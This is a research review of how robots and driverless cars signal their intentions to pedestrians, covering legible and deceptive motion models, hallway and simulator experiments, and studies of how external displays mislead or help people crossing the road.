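To choose a legible movement, the robot's software has to estimate what an observer will believe. The usual model assumes that people expect robots to move efficiently. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, use a version that includes the observer's attention:

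belief in an aim = e^(−cost ÷ λ) ÷ the sum of e^(−cost ÷ λ) over all possible aims

The cost is how inefficient the movement would be for a robot with that aim. Belief falls exponentially as the cost rises. The parameter λ (lambda) stands for inattention, and a higher value makes the observer less certain. With only two passing sides, the formula becomes

belief in the right side = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−difference ÷ λ))

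where the difference is how much more the movement would cost a robot that meant to pass on the left. The table compares an attentive observer with a distracted one.

| Difference in cost | Attentive observer (λ = 1) | Distracted observer (λ = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 56% |
| 3 | 95% | 68% |
| 12 | over 99% | 95% |

Exaggerating the movement from a difference of 1 to a difference of 3 makes the attentive observer nearly certain, but the distracted observer is still wrong or unsure much of the time. Belief depends only on the difference divided by λ, so the distracted observer needs a difference four times as large to reach the same belief. A narrow corridor may not have room for a movement that large. As λ grows without limit, belief approaches 50% whatever the robot does, the same as for someone who never looks up.

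The values in the table are only illustrations. The unit of cost depends on how engineers define it, and Goyal and colleagues did not measure λ for the people in their experiments.

A clear movement is also more useful if it comes early. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore score a whole path by averaging the observer's belief in the robot's true aim, with a weight that falls steadily from the start of the path to zero at the end. Suppose this belief is 50% until the robot shows which side it will pass on, and 100% afterwards. The score is 0.78 if the robot shows its side a quarter of the way along the path, 0.63 if halfway and 0.53 if three-quarters of the way.

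### The limit of exaggeration

With two possible goals, this score can keep rising as the path swings wider, so software that only maximised the score could send the robot on a very long detour. Dragan and Srinivasa tested how wide the path can swing before it stops helping human observers. In an online experiment, 297 people watched a slow, 28-second video of a dot moving towards one of two goals, and stopped it when they felt confident which goal the dot was heading for. Each person saw one of seven paths, from a direct line to a very wide curve.

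People identified the goal sooner as the curve widened, but only up to a limit of 40 on the researchers' scale. The widest path, with a limit of 320, brought no further improvement. In a follow-up, 90 people answered after seeing the first half of a path. Those who saw the widest curve were less confident than those who saw the moderate one, and more likely to think the dot was heading for neither goal.

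The formula cannot predict that reaction because "neither" is not among the aims it includes, so Dragan and Srinivasa limit how far the path may depart from the expected one. A bystander who decides that a robot is broken may stop trying to work out where it is going, and people have good reason to suspect a fault in an emergency.

### Two experiments in a hallway

Goyal and colleagues tested legible motion with people who had to get past a physical robot. They used room dividers to build a hallway 5.8 metres long and 2 metres wide in a laboratory at the University of Michigan. Forty-five people from the university played factory inspectors, walking back and forth to put coloured stickers on a board at each end. A wheeled robot drove the opposite way each time, so each participant kept meeting it head-on.

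Each participant met the robot under five control methods:

- **Destination.** The robot moved so as to make clear which end of the hallway it was heading for.
- **Fixed side.** The software chose a passing side at random, and the robot steered towards it whatever the person did.
- **Adaptive side.** The software predicted which side the person would take and steered the robot to the other.
- **Social Momentum.** This existing method favours movements that reinforce whichever passing side is already emerging.
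- **No signal.** The robot headed for its destination and avoided collisions, with nothing added to show its intention.

The researchers calculated how long before the closest point the robot and the person were reliably on course to pass with their centres at least 0.8 metres apart. They also estimated how much of the avoiding the robot did. Participants rated the robot's competence on a nine-point scale.

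| Method | Safe course set before closest point | Robot's share of avoidance | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| Fixed side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| No signal | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |

The participants walked at about 1.1 metres per second and the robot moved at up to 0.33, so they approached each other at up to 1.4 metres per second. With Social Momentum, they were on a safe course about 2.3 metres before they drew level, compared with about 10 centimetres with the destination method. The 0.28 seconds without a signal is less than the half-second that volunteers in the Tsinghua experiment took just to notice a car.

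Showing the destination failed because people needed to know which side the robot would pass on. A hallway has only two ends, so driving straight was both the predictable and the legible way to head for one of them, but it didn't indicate a passing side. People complained that the robot "took the same path I was moving", and they rated it more likely to bump into them than a robot using Social Momentum or the adaptive method. They also changed speed more abruptly than with any of the three methods that showed a side.

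The fixed-side method provides the best evidence that an early signal helps by itself. People and the robot used the hallway's customary side in 69% of all encounters. The fixed-side robot followed this custom only about half the time, yet the safe course came almost a second earlier than with no signal. But people did not rate it as more competent, and one said it "didn't adapt to my walking style".

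People may not have understood the robot sooner. When asked whether they could quickly and accurately tell where it wanted to go, they gave similar answers for all five methods, although some may have taken the question to mean its destination. The researchers added the timing measure after seeing that result. The measure also partly reflects the robot's movement, because a robot that moves aside puts the pair on a safer course even if the person has inferred nothing. But people did at least 77% of the avoiding under every method, so the robot's movement is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

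### What survived distraction

Another 45 people did the same task while listening to a spoken passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. The robot used three of the methods with them. The researchers compared them with the participants in the first experiment, who had no second task.

| Method | Safe course set, undistracted | Safe course set, distracted |
|---|---|---|
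| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 2.35 s |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 1.78 s |
| No signal | 0.28 s | 0.81 s |

Showing a side still helped when people were distracted, as they too changed speed less abruptly beside the Social Momentum robot than beside the one with no signal. But their ratings no longer differed much among the three methods. A company that relied on questionnaires might wrongly conclude that legible motion is useless around people looking at their phones.

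The safe course came earlier for distracted people under every method, but this does not show that distraction helps. The distracted people walked more slowly, at 0.96 metres per second, which left more time, and the robot did more of the avoiding. They were also different people from those in the first experiment.

Under the observer model, distraction should weaken the signal, but Goyal and colleagues found no evidence that it changed how well any method worked. They suggest that distracted people may respond to movement at the edge of their vision without consciously working out what it means. The distraction may also have been too mild to matter. Ninety-one percent of participants answered every comprehension question correctly, and the researchers think the robot's low speed probably let people concentrate on the listening task without fearing a collision. Someone running from a fire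 could be far less attentive, and a faster robot would leave less time to correct a wrong guess.

### Movement compared with lights, text and speech

A robot can also use words or lights to show what it will do. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared these signals on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. In an online study, 210 people each watched ten clips of about ten seconds, showing the robot meeting someone at a crosswalk, turning, passing someone or starting to move. They then picked one of six answers to predict what it would do next.

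The movement signals were gestures, such as leaning towards a turn or crouching to give way. The researchers did not design them with the legibility formula.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body movement | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Spoken phrase | about 82% |
| Text | about 88% |

People who had no signal did no better than random guessing, which would be right about 17% of the time. Body movement tripled their accuracy, but their average confidence fell from 4.7 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. In an emergency, someone who has guessed correctly but feels unsure may lose time waiting for more evidence before moving.

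The test probably favoured words, because a phrase such as "turning left" almost repeated one of the possible answers and the videos showed the display enlarged. In a corridor, a person may be too far away to read the display, or may not know the language.

Adding a second signal that agreed with the first did not improve on words alone. It did raise confidence, to about 6.1.

The researchers also made some signals contradict each other. In one clip, the text indicated a right turn while the robot's body turned left. Confidence was lower than with matching signals, and it fell further when movement contradicted words or lights than when words and lights contradicted each other. It was still no lower than for a robot that gave no signal, and trust hardly changed.

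This is worrying, because two contradictory signals ought to make people at least as cautious as no signal. In an emergency, a robot could easily create such a conflict by swerving while its display still showed the old plan. Cohen and colleagues report how confident people were but not which signal they believed, which matters more to someone about to step left or right.

Online tests also tend to overestimate how well people understand robot signals. When Schreiter and colleagues repeated their online test with 139 visitors to a museum in Munich, the average share of correct interpretations fell from 65% to 35%, with the largest drop for lights. The visitors watched the robot in a screened-off area where the researchers had tried to minimise distractions, so the share might be even lower in a busy corridor.

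### Aiming the formula at a false goal

To deceive an observer, the software maximises the observer's belief in a decoy instead of the true aim. In the two-sided example, a movement with a difference of 3 in favour of the wrong side would leave an attentive observer 95% sure that the robot was going to that side.

In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) asked six volunteers and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths. The volunteers usually exaggerated the movement towards the wrong goal and turned to the right one late. The researchers reproduced this strategy mathematically, along with two others, which were to switch back and forth between goals and to keep the goal ambiguous for as long as possible. In an online test with 313 people, exaggeration was the most deceptive strategy.

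The ambiguous path ran straight up the middle, yet a surprising number of people were very confident that the robot was "clearly" heading for one goal or the other. This matters even for robots that aren't designed to deceive, because engineers can't assume that bystanders will wait when a robot moves ambiguously. Some will wrongly think they know where it is heading and act on that belief.

The researchers also had 12 people play a game in which they tried to grab the bottle a robot arm was reaching for before the arm got to it. After two rounds in which the arm took the bottle it moved towards, it moved towards one bottle and took the other. Players' trust in the robot fell. Seven thought the deception was intentional, while three of the other five thought the arm had to move that way for mechanical reasons, such as needing to stretch. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a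 robot's movement can mislead people who don't suspect that anyone designed it to do so.

Deception works less well when a robot repeats it. If there are only two goals and the robot always signals the wrong one, people soon learn to choose the other. A bystander in an emergency may meet the robot only once and so have no chance to learn. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that plans paths to be clear to some observers and misleading to others, taking into account what each can see.

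A robot can also mislead people by accident. Suppose the hospital robot moves to the nurse's right to show its passing side, then has to cut left because the trolley rolls into its path. The nurse may already have stepped left, and the robot has followed much the same route as one using a decoy. The formula from the deception research offers a partial remedy because it can measure how misleading a movement would be. Software choosing between two safe escape routes could use it to prefer the one less likely to send a bystander the wrong way.

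### When the hazard is close

Exaggerating the sideways movement adds little to a robot's path when there is plenty of room ahead. The table shows how much longer the path becomes if the robot moves diagonally to one side instead of driving straight.

| Distance ahead | Extra path for 0.5 m sideways | Extra path for 1 m sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 2 cm | 10 cm |
| 3 m | 4 cm | 16 cm |
| 1 m | 12 cm | 41 cm |

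If a robot can avoid a collision by moving half a metre to the side, moving a full metre to make its intention clearer lengthens its path by 8 centimetres when it starts the move 5 metres away, and by 29 centimetres when it starts 1 metre away. At 1 metre per second, this adds 0.08 and 0.29 seconds.

The time needed to move sideways is a tighter limit. A robot that accelerates sideways at 1 metre per second squared moves only 3 centimetres in the first quarter of a second, which a bystander could easily miss. It has moved 12 centimetres after half a second and 50 after a full second. If the robot drives at 1 metre per second towards someone walking at 1.1, they get 2.1 metres closer each second. A robot that detects the hazard when they are 2 metres apart therefore has just enough time to move the half-metre it needs, but not enough to exaggerate the movement.

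Other signals don't solve the problem at that distance. Saying "turning left" at an ordinary rate takes about 0.8 seconds, during which the robot and the person get 1.7 metres closer. A light can come on at once, but most people did not understand the turn signal that Schreiter and colleagues tested. The robot should usually brake as hard as it safely can. Braking gives both of them more time, though it doesn't show the person which side to take, and pedestrians already use a vehicle's slowing as a cue.

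Exaggerating its movement can also bring the robot closer to an obstacle. Dragan and Srinivasa show a case in which the legible path passes much nearer to an obstacle than the expected path, because swinging that way makes it clearer which of two goals the robot is heading for. In a corridor, the obstacle could be a wall or a second bystander.

The hallway robot's software added together safety, efficiency and a reward for showing the robot's intention in a single score, so a large enough reward could in principle outweigh some loss of distance from people or obstacles. In emergencies, it would be safer to first rule out every path that comes too close to a person or obstacle, then choose the one that shows the robot's intention most clearly.

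A robot can calculate a new path quickly. The hallway software updated its plan 20 times a second, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels only 5 centimetres between updates. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes software that scores each next action separately instead of planning a whole path. It compares how likely the action would be for the intended goal with how likely it would be for the goal most easily confused with it. The software is meant to show the user of an assistive robot arm which object the arm is reaching for, but a robot that has to change course suddenly could use the same comparison.

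A strong signal is also harder to reverse. In the two-sided model, a robot that has signaled a pass on the right with a difference of 3 must shift the difference by 6 to make an attentive observer 95% sure that it will pass on the left. If its first signal had a difference of only 1, a shift of 4 would be enough. This supports Pagliarani and colleagues' advice that robots should move more predictably as they become less certain. A robot that detects a clear path can signal its side early and visibly, but one that may have to change sides should slow down before it signals either.

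That advice has not been tested in dangerous situations, because all the experiments took place in calm settings. People watched slow videos, visited a museum, played a game or walked past a robot they knew was coming. The hallway robot changed sides to suit the person, never because something had suddenly blocked its way.

Researchers could easily stage a safe version of that situation by having the robot signal one side, then switch to the other when a light foam barrier drops in front of it. They could vary how late the barrier drops to find out when people can no longer follow the change, and whether they cope better if the robot stops first.

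## Displays that tell pedestrians a driverless car will stop

A robot in a corridor can show its intention by moving to one side, but a car that stays in its lane can show pedestrians little more than a change of speed. An external display can also announce that the car will stop. Most experiments with these displays use simulated crossings where the car does what the display announces. A few also test what people do when the display is wrong, or when it is right but meant for someone else.

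### What pedestrians can see without a display

Pedestrians judge whether a car will stop mainly by its movement, but gentle braking is hard to see at first. The table compares a car that keeps going with one that approaches at 48 km/h and starts to brake 43 metres away, slowing by 2.24 metres per second every second.

| Time since braking began | Distance if the car brakes | Distance if it keeps going |
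|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 30.7 m | 29.6 m |
| 2 s | 20.7 m | 16.2 m |
| 3 s | 12.8 m | 2.8 m |

One second after a car starts braking gently, it is about a metre behind where it would have been at constant speed. A pedestrian 30 metres away who is looking almost straight at the car has to notice that difference, whereas a light can come on immediately. In an emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared, the difference after one second is 4 metres, so the pedestrian can see much sooner that the car is braking. A display therefore helps most when a car stops gently and least when it brakes as hard as it can.

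Sceptics of these displays can cite *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026), in which 40 people crossed a virtual road in front of an automated car that always stopped for them. A pulsing light band improved their ratings of the car but did not significantly change how soon they stepped into the road.

In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) found that displays on automated cars can shorten the time pedestrians wait before crossing. They put 45 people at the edge of a virtual street with two lanes of automated cars. When no car had a display, people waited 11.7 seconds on average. When the cars in the nearer lane displayed a statement ("braking" or "driving"), the average wait fell to 8.9 seconds, and when they displayed an instruction ("walk" or "stop"), it fell to 7.6 seconds.

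In the same experiment, people waited between 13.4 and 15.0 seconds when cars in both lanes had displays, longer than when no cars had them. This is the sceptics' strongest evidence. A display seems to help a pedestrian who has one car to interpret, but interpreting several displays at once can take longer than judging the traffic without them.

### The Leeds and Delft experiment

Later work on overtrust in displays builds on an experiment that researchers in Leeds and Delft reported in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020). Sixty students and university employees aged 18 to 35 each tried 50 times to cross a single-lane road in a simulator, a nine-metre-long room where they could walk freely while projectors displayed the street.

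In one experiment, a car came round a corner at 48 km/h. In two-thirds of the ordinary trials it stopped for the pedestrian, starting to brake either 33 or 43 metres away. In three-quarters of those stops, a thick white band of light pulsed around the top of the car and its grille. The researchers had made the band brighter after people in pilot tests overlooked it. They told participants in the consent form that the light meant the car was yielding, and that without the light it might or might not yield.

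The light came on one second before the car began to brake for half the participants, and one second after for the others. Based on the study's speeds and braking rates, the light gave the following warning times before the car stopped.

| Car starts to brake | Early light | Late light |
|---|---|---|
| 43 m away | 7.0 s | 5.0 s |
| 33 m away | 5.5 s | 3.5 s |

People entered the road sooner when the light was on than when it was off, and those shown the early light entered sooner than those shown the late one. People also trusted the car more and considered the crossing less risky when the light was on.

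In a failure trial after 36 crossings, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept its speed and arrived 2.8 seconds later. Almost everyone had walked to the kerb and stopped. Some set off as soon as the light came on, and some of these realised about a second before the car arrived that it was not slowing, and stepped back.

The researchers left seven people out of the analysis because they had repeatedly walked in front of cars that were not stopping. Of the remaining 53 people, 19 (36%) were on the road as the car passed. In a total of 636 earlier encounters with a car that drove on without a light, the same 53 people had been on the road only four times. The car moved in the same way each time, so the light almost certainly caused the difference.

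The people who walked into the road may have overtrusted the light, but it was reasonable to believe it. The researchers had told them what it meant, and it had been correct in all 18 ordinary trials they had seen by then. It is still worrying that they didn't check the light against the movement of a car they could see, when a mistake would have meant being hit. About two-thirds of participants stayed off the road, which suggests that most people still relied on the car's movement over the light.

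### Announcing a stop before it begins

At the first failure, about the same share of each group was mistakenly on the road, with 10 of the 28 people in the early group and 9 of the 25 in the late group. Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected the early light to cause more mistakes because it had taught people to act before the car slowed.

The late group's result is more surprising. In every earlier trial with the light, the car had already slowed by 8 to 11 km/h when the light came on. In the failure trial, the car had not slowed at all, yet over a third of the group walked out. They may not have been watching for braking, or they may have been unable to see one second of braking from that distance. Either way, delaying a light until the car brakes does not by itself teach people to watch for braking.

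A second failure trial came 12 crossings later. This time nobody in the early group was on the road, but five people in the late group were. The researchers suggest that the early group had learned to wait and check the car's movement, which they could do while still benefiting from the light. The late group had less time for both. That explanation is plausible, but it is based on five people and the researchers did not predict it.

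An early light comes on one second before anything in the car's movement confirms that it will stop. If the car's plan changes in that second, pedestrians may already have acted on the light. If one light in 10,000 were false and people responded as they did in Leeds, 36 people would be on the road as the car went past for every million lights. Automatic emergency braking would save some of them, but only if the car detected them early enough.

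The delay also has a drawback. Some participants in the study by Colley and colleagues complained that the light came on too late to be useful, and the researchers recommend a signal three to five seconds before the car would arrive. At 50 km/h, the car would then be 42 to 69 metres away. A car that brakes as gently as the one in Leeds needs about 43 metres to stop from that speed, so a light three seconds ahead could come on just as braking begins, while one five seconds ahead would come on almost two seconds before braking.

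The three-second version is the better choice. Manufacturers could connect the light to the brakes so that it cannot come on while the car holds its speed, which would have prevented the failure staged in Leeds. The car could still brake for a moment and then drive on. In an emergency there is even less reason to announce a stop early, because pedestrians can quickly see hard braking and the car's plan is more likely to change. Displays that come on only just before an impact give pedestrians far less time to respond and raise different problems.

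### Showing how sure the car is

A car could also show its prediction and how confident it is in it. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Uncertainty on Display* with 26 people who crossed a virtual street at night. As the car began to brake, a screen on its front displayed "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence level of either 90% or 20%. In two other conditions, the car showed its confidence through movement. It slowed, sped up again and then stopped, more abruptly when its confidence was supposed to be low. The car always projected a green zebra crossing onto the road after it had stopped.

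People rated the percentages clearer than the movement, and felt safer and trusted the car more when they saw the percentages. Ratings also rose with the car's confidence. Seven people recognised the uneven movement as hesitation or uncertainty, but others thought the car had a fault or had changed its decision.

The confidence percentage also confused people. Four took it for the battery level, and one at first thought the display was an advertisement. Even people who understood that it meant confidence could easily have misread 20% as the chance that the car would stop. It stood for the car's confidence about the pedestrian and its decision to yield, and a car designed to be cautious may stop because that confidence is low.

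Even a high number is not reassuring if people take it literally. Someone who crosses in front of ten cars, each 90% likely to stop, should expect one to keep going. Several participants said they would wait for 100%, and one described even 95% as insecure.

The car in Luo and colleagues' study stopped every time, so the study measured how people felt about the percentages it displayed but cannot show whether they keep pedestrians from trusting the car too much. Testing this would require trials in which the car sometimes displays a low percentage and drives on. Until such trials are done, a car that is unsure would do better to slow down early and not display a percentage.

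### Drivers and cyclists see the same light

Everyone near a car can see a light on its outside, so Colley and colleagues had each of their 40 participants meet an automated car, with and without a light band, as a pedestrian, a driver and a cyclist. The band ran around all four sides of the car and pulsed cyan when the car was giving way. Participants used a steering wheel and pedals as drivers, and a stationary bicycle with a wind machine as cyclists.

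The drivers reached a junction where three cars each had to wait for another under German priority rules, so one had to give way. The cyclists rode straight past a side road while automated cars waited to turn right across their path.

| Measure | Without the light | With the light |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety, all roles (−3 to +3) | 0.64 | 1.62 |
| Trust, all roles (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 |
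| Mental demand, all roles (1 to 20) | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Drivers: time before entering the junction | 15.1 s | 13.8 s |
| Cyclists: time before entering the junction | 18.8 s | 20.2 s |

The light helped break the deadlock for drivers but made cyclists slower. In most conditions, cyclists looked at the automated cars more when the light was on, so they may have held back to read it. A cyclist who has to balance, steer and watch a car at an angle has less attention to spare than someone standing at a kerb. The simulator could also have made cyclists slower, since participants found the bicycle's brakes slow to respond.

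Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve all three groups. The ratings support this when the person who sees the light is the one the car is yielding to, as was the case in every trial. On a real street, a driver could see a light meant for a pedestrian and pull out in front of a car that is about to move off again.

### Deaf and hard-of-hearing pedestrians

People who cannot hear an approaching car depend more on seeing it. Some try to catch the driver's eye or signal by hand before they cross, according to earlier research cited in *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues, 2026), but a driverless car has no driver to respond.

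The researchers began with two focus groups, made up of six deaf or hard-of-hearing people and six specialists in accessibility or vehicle displays. Participants watched videos of six designs and ranked a light band first, closely followed by text and then symbols. They wanted displays to combine several kinds of signal, so that a colour-blind person could read the text and a dyslexic person could use the light. They also wanted displays to show what the car was doing and let pedestrians decide whether to cross.

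A virtual-reality experiment followed, with 32 participants, half of them deaf or hard of hearing. The car had no visual display, a light band alone, or a light band with either text or a symbol, each with and without speech. The text changed from "slowing" to "stopped", and the symbol changed from a standing figure to a walking one. The walking figure comes close to the crossing advice that the focus groups had wanted to avoid, because pedestrians know it from traffic lights as permission to cross.

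Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants spent more time looking at the car than hearing participants did. Visual displays and speech both improved trust, perceived safety and usefulness, but only the visual displays led people to enter the road sooner and look at the car for less time.

Timing may be part of the reason. The car started to speak 1.5 seconds after it began to slow, and the sentence took 1.3 seconds, so listeners had the whole message after 2.8 seconds. In an emergency stop from 50 km/h at 8 metres per second squared, the car would stop after 1.7 seconds, before the sentence ended. Speech is still worth including for blind pedestrians, who cannot use a light, but it would have to be shorter and start when the car begins to brake.

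People who spend less time looking at the car could spend more time watching the far lane. The experiment cannot show whether they did, because that lane emptied soon after each trial began.

### Statements and instructions on a two-lane street

Ye and colleagues tested displays with traffic in both lanes. The cars moved at 14 km/h, about 16 metres apart, and those in each lane displayed statements, instructions or nothing. In some trials only one lane yielded. Participants were 20 to 28 years old and crossed 18 times each while a headset tracked their eyes.

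Statements took more of people's attention than instructions did. When only the near cars had displays, people spent 19% of the time they looked at those cars reading a statement, or 14% reading an instruction. When only the far cars had displays, 34% of people's gaze at the traffic went to the far lane with statements and 27% with instructions, compared with 17% when there were no displays. People also rated instructions as more useful and more satisfying than statements.

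The researchers then counted how many people a message had misled. A person counted as misled if they spent unusually little time both looking at the cars that were not yielding and waiting for them, compared with trials in which the yielding cars had no display. The definition did not require a collision or near miss. Each percentage below comes from 45 people.

| Yielding lane | Near car displays | Far car displays | Misled |
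|---|---|---|---|
| Far | Nothing | "Walk" | 53% |
| Far | Nothing | "Braking" | 11% |
| Far | "Stop" | "Walk" | 47% |
| Far | "Stop" | "Braking" | 11% |
| Far | "Driving" | "Walk" | 9% |
| Far | "Driving" | "Braking" | 7% |
| Near | "Walk" | Nothing | 42% |
| Near | "Braking" | Nothing | 16% |
| Near | "Walk" | "Stop" or "Driving" | 4% |
| Near | "Braking" | "Stop" or "Driving" | 29–31% |

A "walk" message on a far car misled about half the participants into paying too little attention to the near cars, which they would reach first. A "braking" message on the same car misled about one in nine. Both messages were true of the car that displayed them, but pedestrians can easily take "walk" to apply to the whole street, whereas "braking" describes only one car.

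A near car that displayed "stop" hardly reduced the effect, perhaps because people had two contradictory orders and no reason to prefer either. (The paper's text attributes the 47% to a near car displaying a statement, but its results table and statistical model both indicate an instruction.) When the near car displayed "driving", the share fell to 9%. That word told people what the near car was doing, which they could weigh against the far car's order.

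The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern, with "braking" misleading far more people than "walk" when the near car yielded and both cars had displays. Ye and colleagues suggest that instructions cause less confusion because they are easier to interpret, but that does not explain why a message on the far car made "walk" safer and "braking" more misleading. Statements are the safer choice when the yielding car is in the far lane, but the evidence is mixed when it is in the near lane.

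Displays also reduced people's safety margins. Without displays, cars in the near lane reached the pedestrian's crossing point an average of 2.6 seconds after the pedestrian had left it. With displays in one lane, the gap was between 1.7 and 2.0 seconds, and with displays in both lanes, it was between 1.2 and 1.9 seconds. The researchers count a gap under 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict, and people misled by a car in the far lane were significantly more likely to have one in the near lane. The same mistakes would leave less time to recover at ordinary city speeds.

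### When a true message reaches the wrong person

The same problem can arise in a single lane. Suppose a woman is standing at the kerb 20 metres before a crossing where a man is waiting. A car travelling at 48 km/h is going to stop 3 metres short of the man, braking as gently as in the first table. Its light comes on a second before it brakes, when the car is about 37 metres from the woman. The car slows as signalled but is still doing 31 km/h when it passes her, about three seconds after the light came on.

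The woman's situation is almost the same as the one in the Leeds failure trial, in which the light came on at 38 metres. Here, though, the light is accurate and the car really is slowing, so even if she checks its movement before stepping out, she may misjudge whether it is safe to cross. A light connected to the brakes would not protect her either.

Kaleefathullah and colleagues recognised this possibility and recommend teaching pedestrians that a light may be meant for someone further along the road. Their second failure trial offers some hope, since the whole early group stayed off the road after one bad experience, but a fifth of the late group made the mistake again. The teaching also has to fit the situation, because people in the simulator needed to learn to check that the car was slowing, whereas the woman has to judge whether it will stop before it reaches her.

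The most direct remedy is to show whom the message is for. One design that Xu and colleagues showed their focus groups used a small square of light on the windscreen, which pointed towards the detected pedestrian and followed them across the road. Participants ranked it last of the six designs and rated its mental workload at 15.9 on a 21-point scale, compared with 7.0 for a plain light band. The test involved only twelve people watching videos, so it is not conclusive, but a signal that takes that much effort to understand is unlikely to work in three seconds.

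Another of the six designs projected a shape onto the road ahead, and the end of the shape eventually marked where the car would stop. The woman needs to know this. But the projection reached only 10 metres, and it moved with the car until the car was within 10 metres of its stopping point. In the example, the car passes the woman 17 metres before that point, so the projection would stop moving only after the car had passed her. A projection that reached 40 metres and stayed fixed from when the car began to brake could warn her in time, if she could see it in daylight.

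For streets with several lanes, Ye and colleagues recommend consistent displays and coordination between cars. Consistency alone is not enough, because when cars in both lanes displayed instructions, the far car still misled 47% of people. Statements in both lanes reduced this to 7% but produced the longest average wait, 15.0 seconds. Cars could coordinate by radio, with the yielding car withholding its message while another car approaches in the next lane. This would work only if the approaching car had a radio or the yielding car could detect it.

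A driverless car could wait until it has stopped and then display "stopped", which would be true for everyone who reads it. But pedestrians would lose the advance notice that makes a display useful when a car brakes gently, so showing "slowing" and then "stopped" is a reasonable compromise. Even then, a pedestrian who steps out in front of the stopped car still has to look for traffic in the next lane, and the car may be blocking their view.

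## Car displays in the last seconds before a collision

A pedestrian who walks out from behind a parked van may have about a second before a car arrives, which is too little time for messages such as "slowing" and "stopped" to be much use. In *Get Out of The Way!*, Bazilinskyy, Kooijman and colleagues (2022) tested whether a display could still help by showing people which way to move.

### The Delft experiment

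The researchers, most of them at Delft University of Technology, put 20 pairs of people into a shared virtual street. One person in each pair sat at a steering wheel, and the other wore a motion-capture suit and walked across the laboratory. The car travelled at a constant 30 km/h, and the driver could steer but not brake.

In one scenario, the car came round a corner 15.5 metres from a zebra crossing, with a building and a parked car blocking the view. In the other, a lorry stopped at the crossing and the car overtook it in the next lane. Pedestrians started walking on a green signal, timed so that they would meet the car. A warning appeared on the driver's dashboard when the car was about 15 metres, or 1.8 seconds, from the pedestrian.

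In half of these trials, the front of the car then lit up with a walking figure and arrows pointing to the pedestrian's left or right. In the corner scenario, the display came on when the car was 9.2 metres away, 1.1 seconds before it arrived. In the lorry scenario, it came on when the car was 8.1 metres away, 1.0 seconds before it arrived. Each pair did 12 of these trials, mixed with eight in which an automated car stopped. The researchers had shown pedestrians a picture of the display and told them to follow the arrows.

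| Measure | Corner, no display | Corner, display | Lorry, no display | Lorry, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving backwards as the car passed | 5% | 21% | 18% | 47% |
| Collisions | 0% | 2% | 7% | 5% |
| Distance from centre of car | 2.80 m | 2.66 m | 3.53 m | 3.89 m |
| Understood what the car would do (1 to 7) | 3.00 | 3.58 | 3.21 | 4.09 |
| Noticed the display | – | 70% | – | 84% |
| Reported following it | – | 42% | – | 63% |

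In both scenarios, more people moved backwards with the display than without it. In the lorry scenario, people also understood the car better with the display. The differences in collisions and distance were not statistically significant. Collisions were rare anyway because the drivers usually steered clear.

Pedestrians who moved backwards did not necessarily get out of the way. The measure counted any backward speed, and many pedestrians in the lorry scenario had already stopped, so a small shift of weight could have counted. When the car passed in the corner scenario, pedestrians were on average 3.15 metres along the crossing without the display and 3.14 metres with it. The arrows changed some people's direction but had no measurable effect on their position. That fits the Tsinghua figures, since noticing a car and stepping back took longer than the roughly one second they had here.

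Pedestrians missed the display in 23% of trials, although they knew it might appear. Someone with no reason to expect it would probably miss it more often. *Over time and under pressure*, a virtual-reality study of 30 pedestrians, found that people in a hurry looked at an automated vehicle 91% less than people who were not. Being in a hurry is different from being in danger, but in either case a pedestrian who isn't looking at the car won't see the arrows on it.

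All the participants were young. Lee, Madigan and Wang (2026) note in *Crossing in the dark* that much research on displays has focused on younger pedestrians in daylight. Pedestrians rated the simulation's realism at only 3.9 out of 7. The simulation had no sound, and some people failed to notice the car in their first trial for that reason, according to *The working of a directional External Human-Machine Interface in near-collision*, a student report on the same experiment by Mallant, Middelweerd and colleagues.

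### Arrows that pointed the wrong way

In the corner scenario, the arrows were wrong in 28 of 57 trials. The software set their direction from the car's position on the road, which it detected with two invisible boxes side by side. Drivers often came out of the corner wide and touched the left box first, then steered to the right and passed behind the pedestrian. By then, the arrows were directing the pedestrian to step back into the car's path.

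This accidentally tested what happens when the arrows are wrong. It did little visible harm, perhaps because many people did not follow the arrows and the drivers could steer around those who did. It also makes the corner results hard to interpret, since some of the people who stepped back were obeying a bad instruction. Mallant and colleagues tried instead to base the arrows on the driver's first movement of the wheel, but could not send that signal over the network to the pedestrian's computer.

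An automated car could base its arrows on its planned path, so they should be wrong less often, though the plan could still change.

### The case for an instruction

At ordinary crossings, a "walk" message can mislead people about other cars. Bazilinskyy and colleagues still chose an instruction because there is so little time before a collision. If a car displays "swerving left", a pedestrian facing it has to read the words, work out that the car's left is her right, and then decide to go the other way. An arrow showing her where to go removes most of those steps, and she may be able to take it in without looking straight at it.

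The argument is sensible, but the experiment does not test it. It compared the arrows only with no display, so the results cannot show whether arrows or a statement works better.

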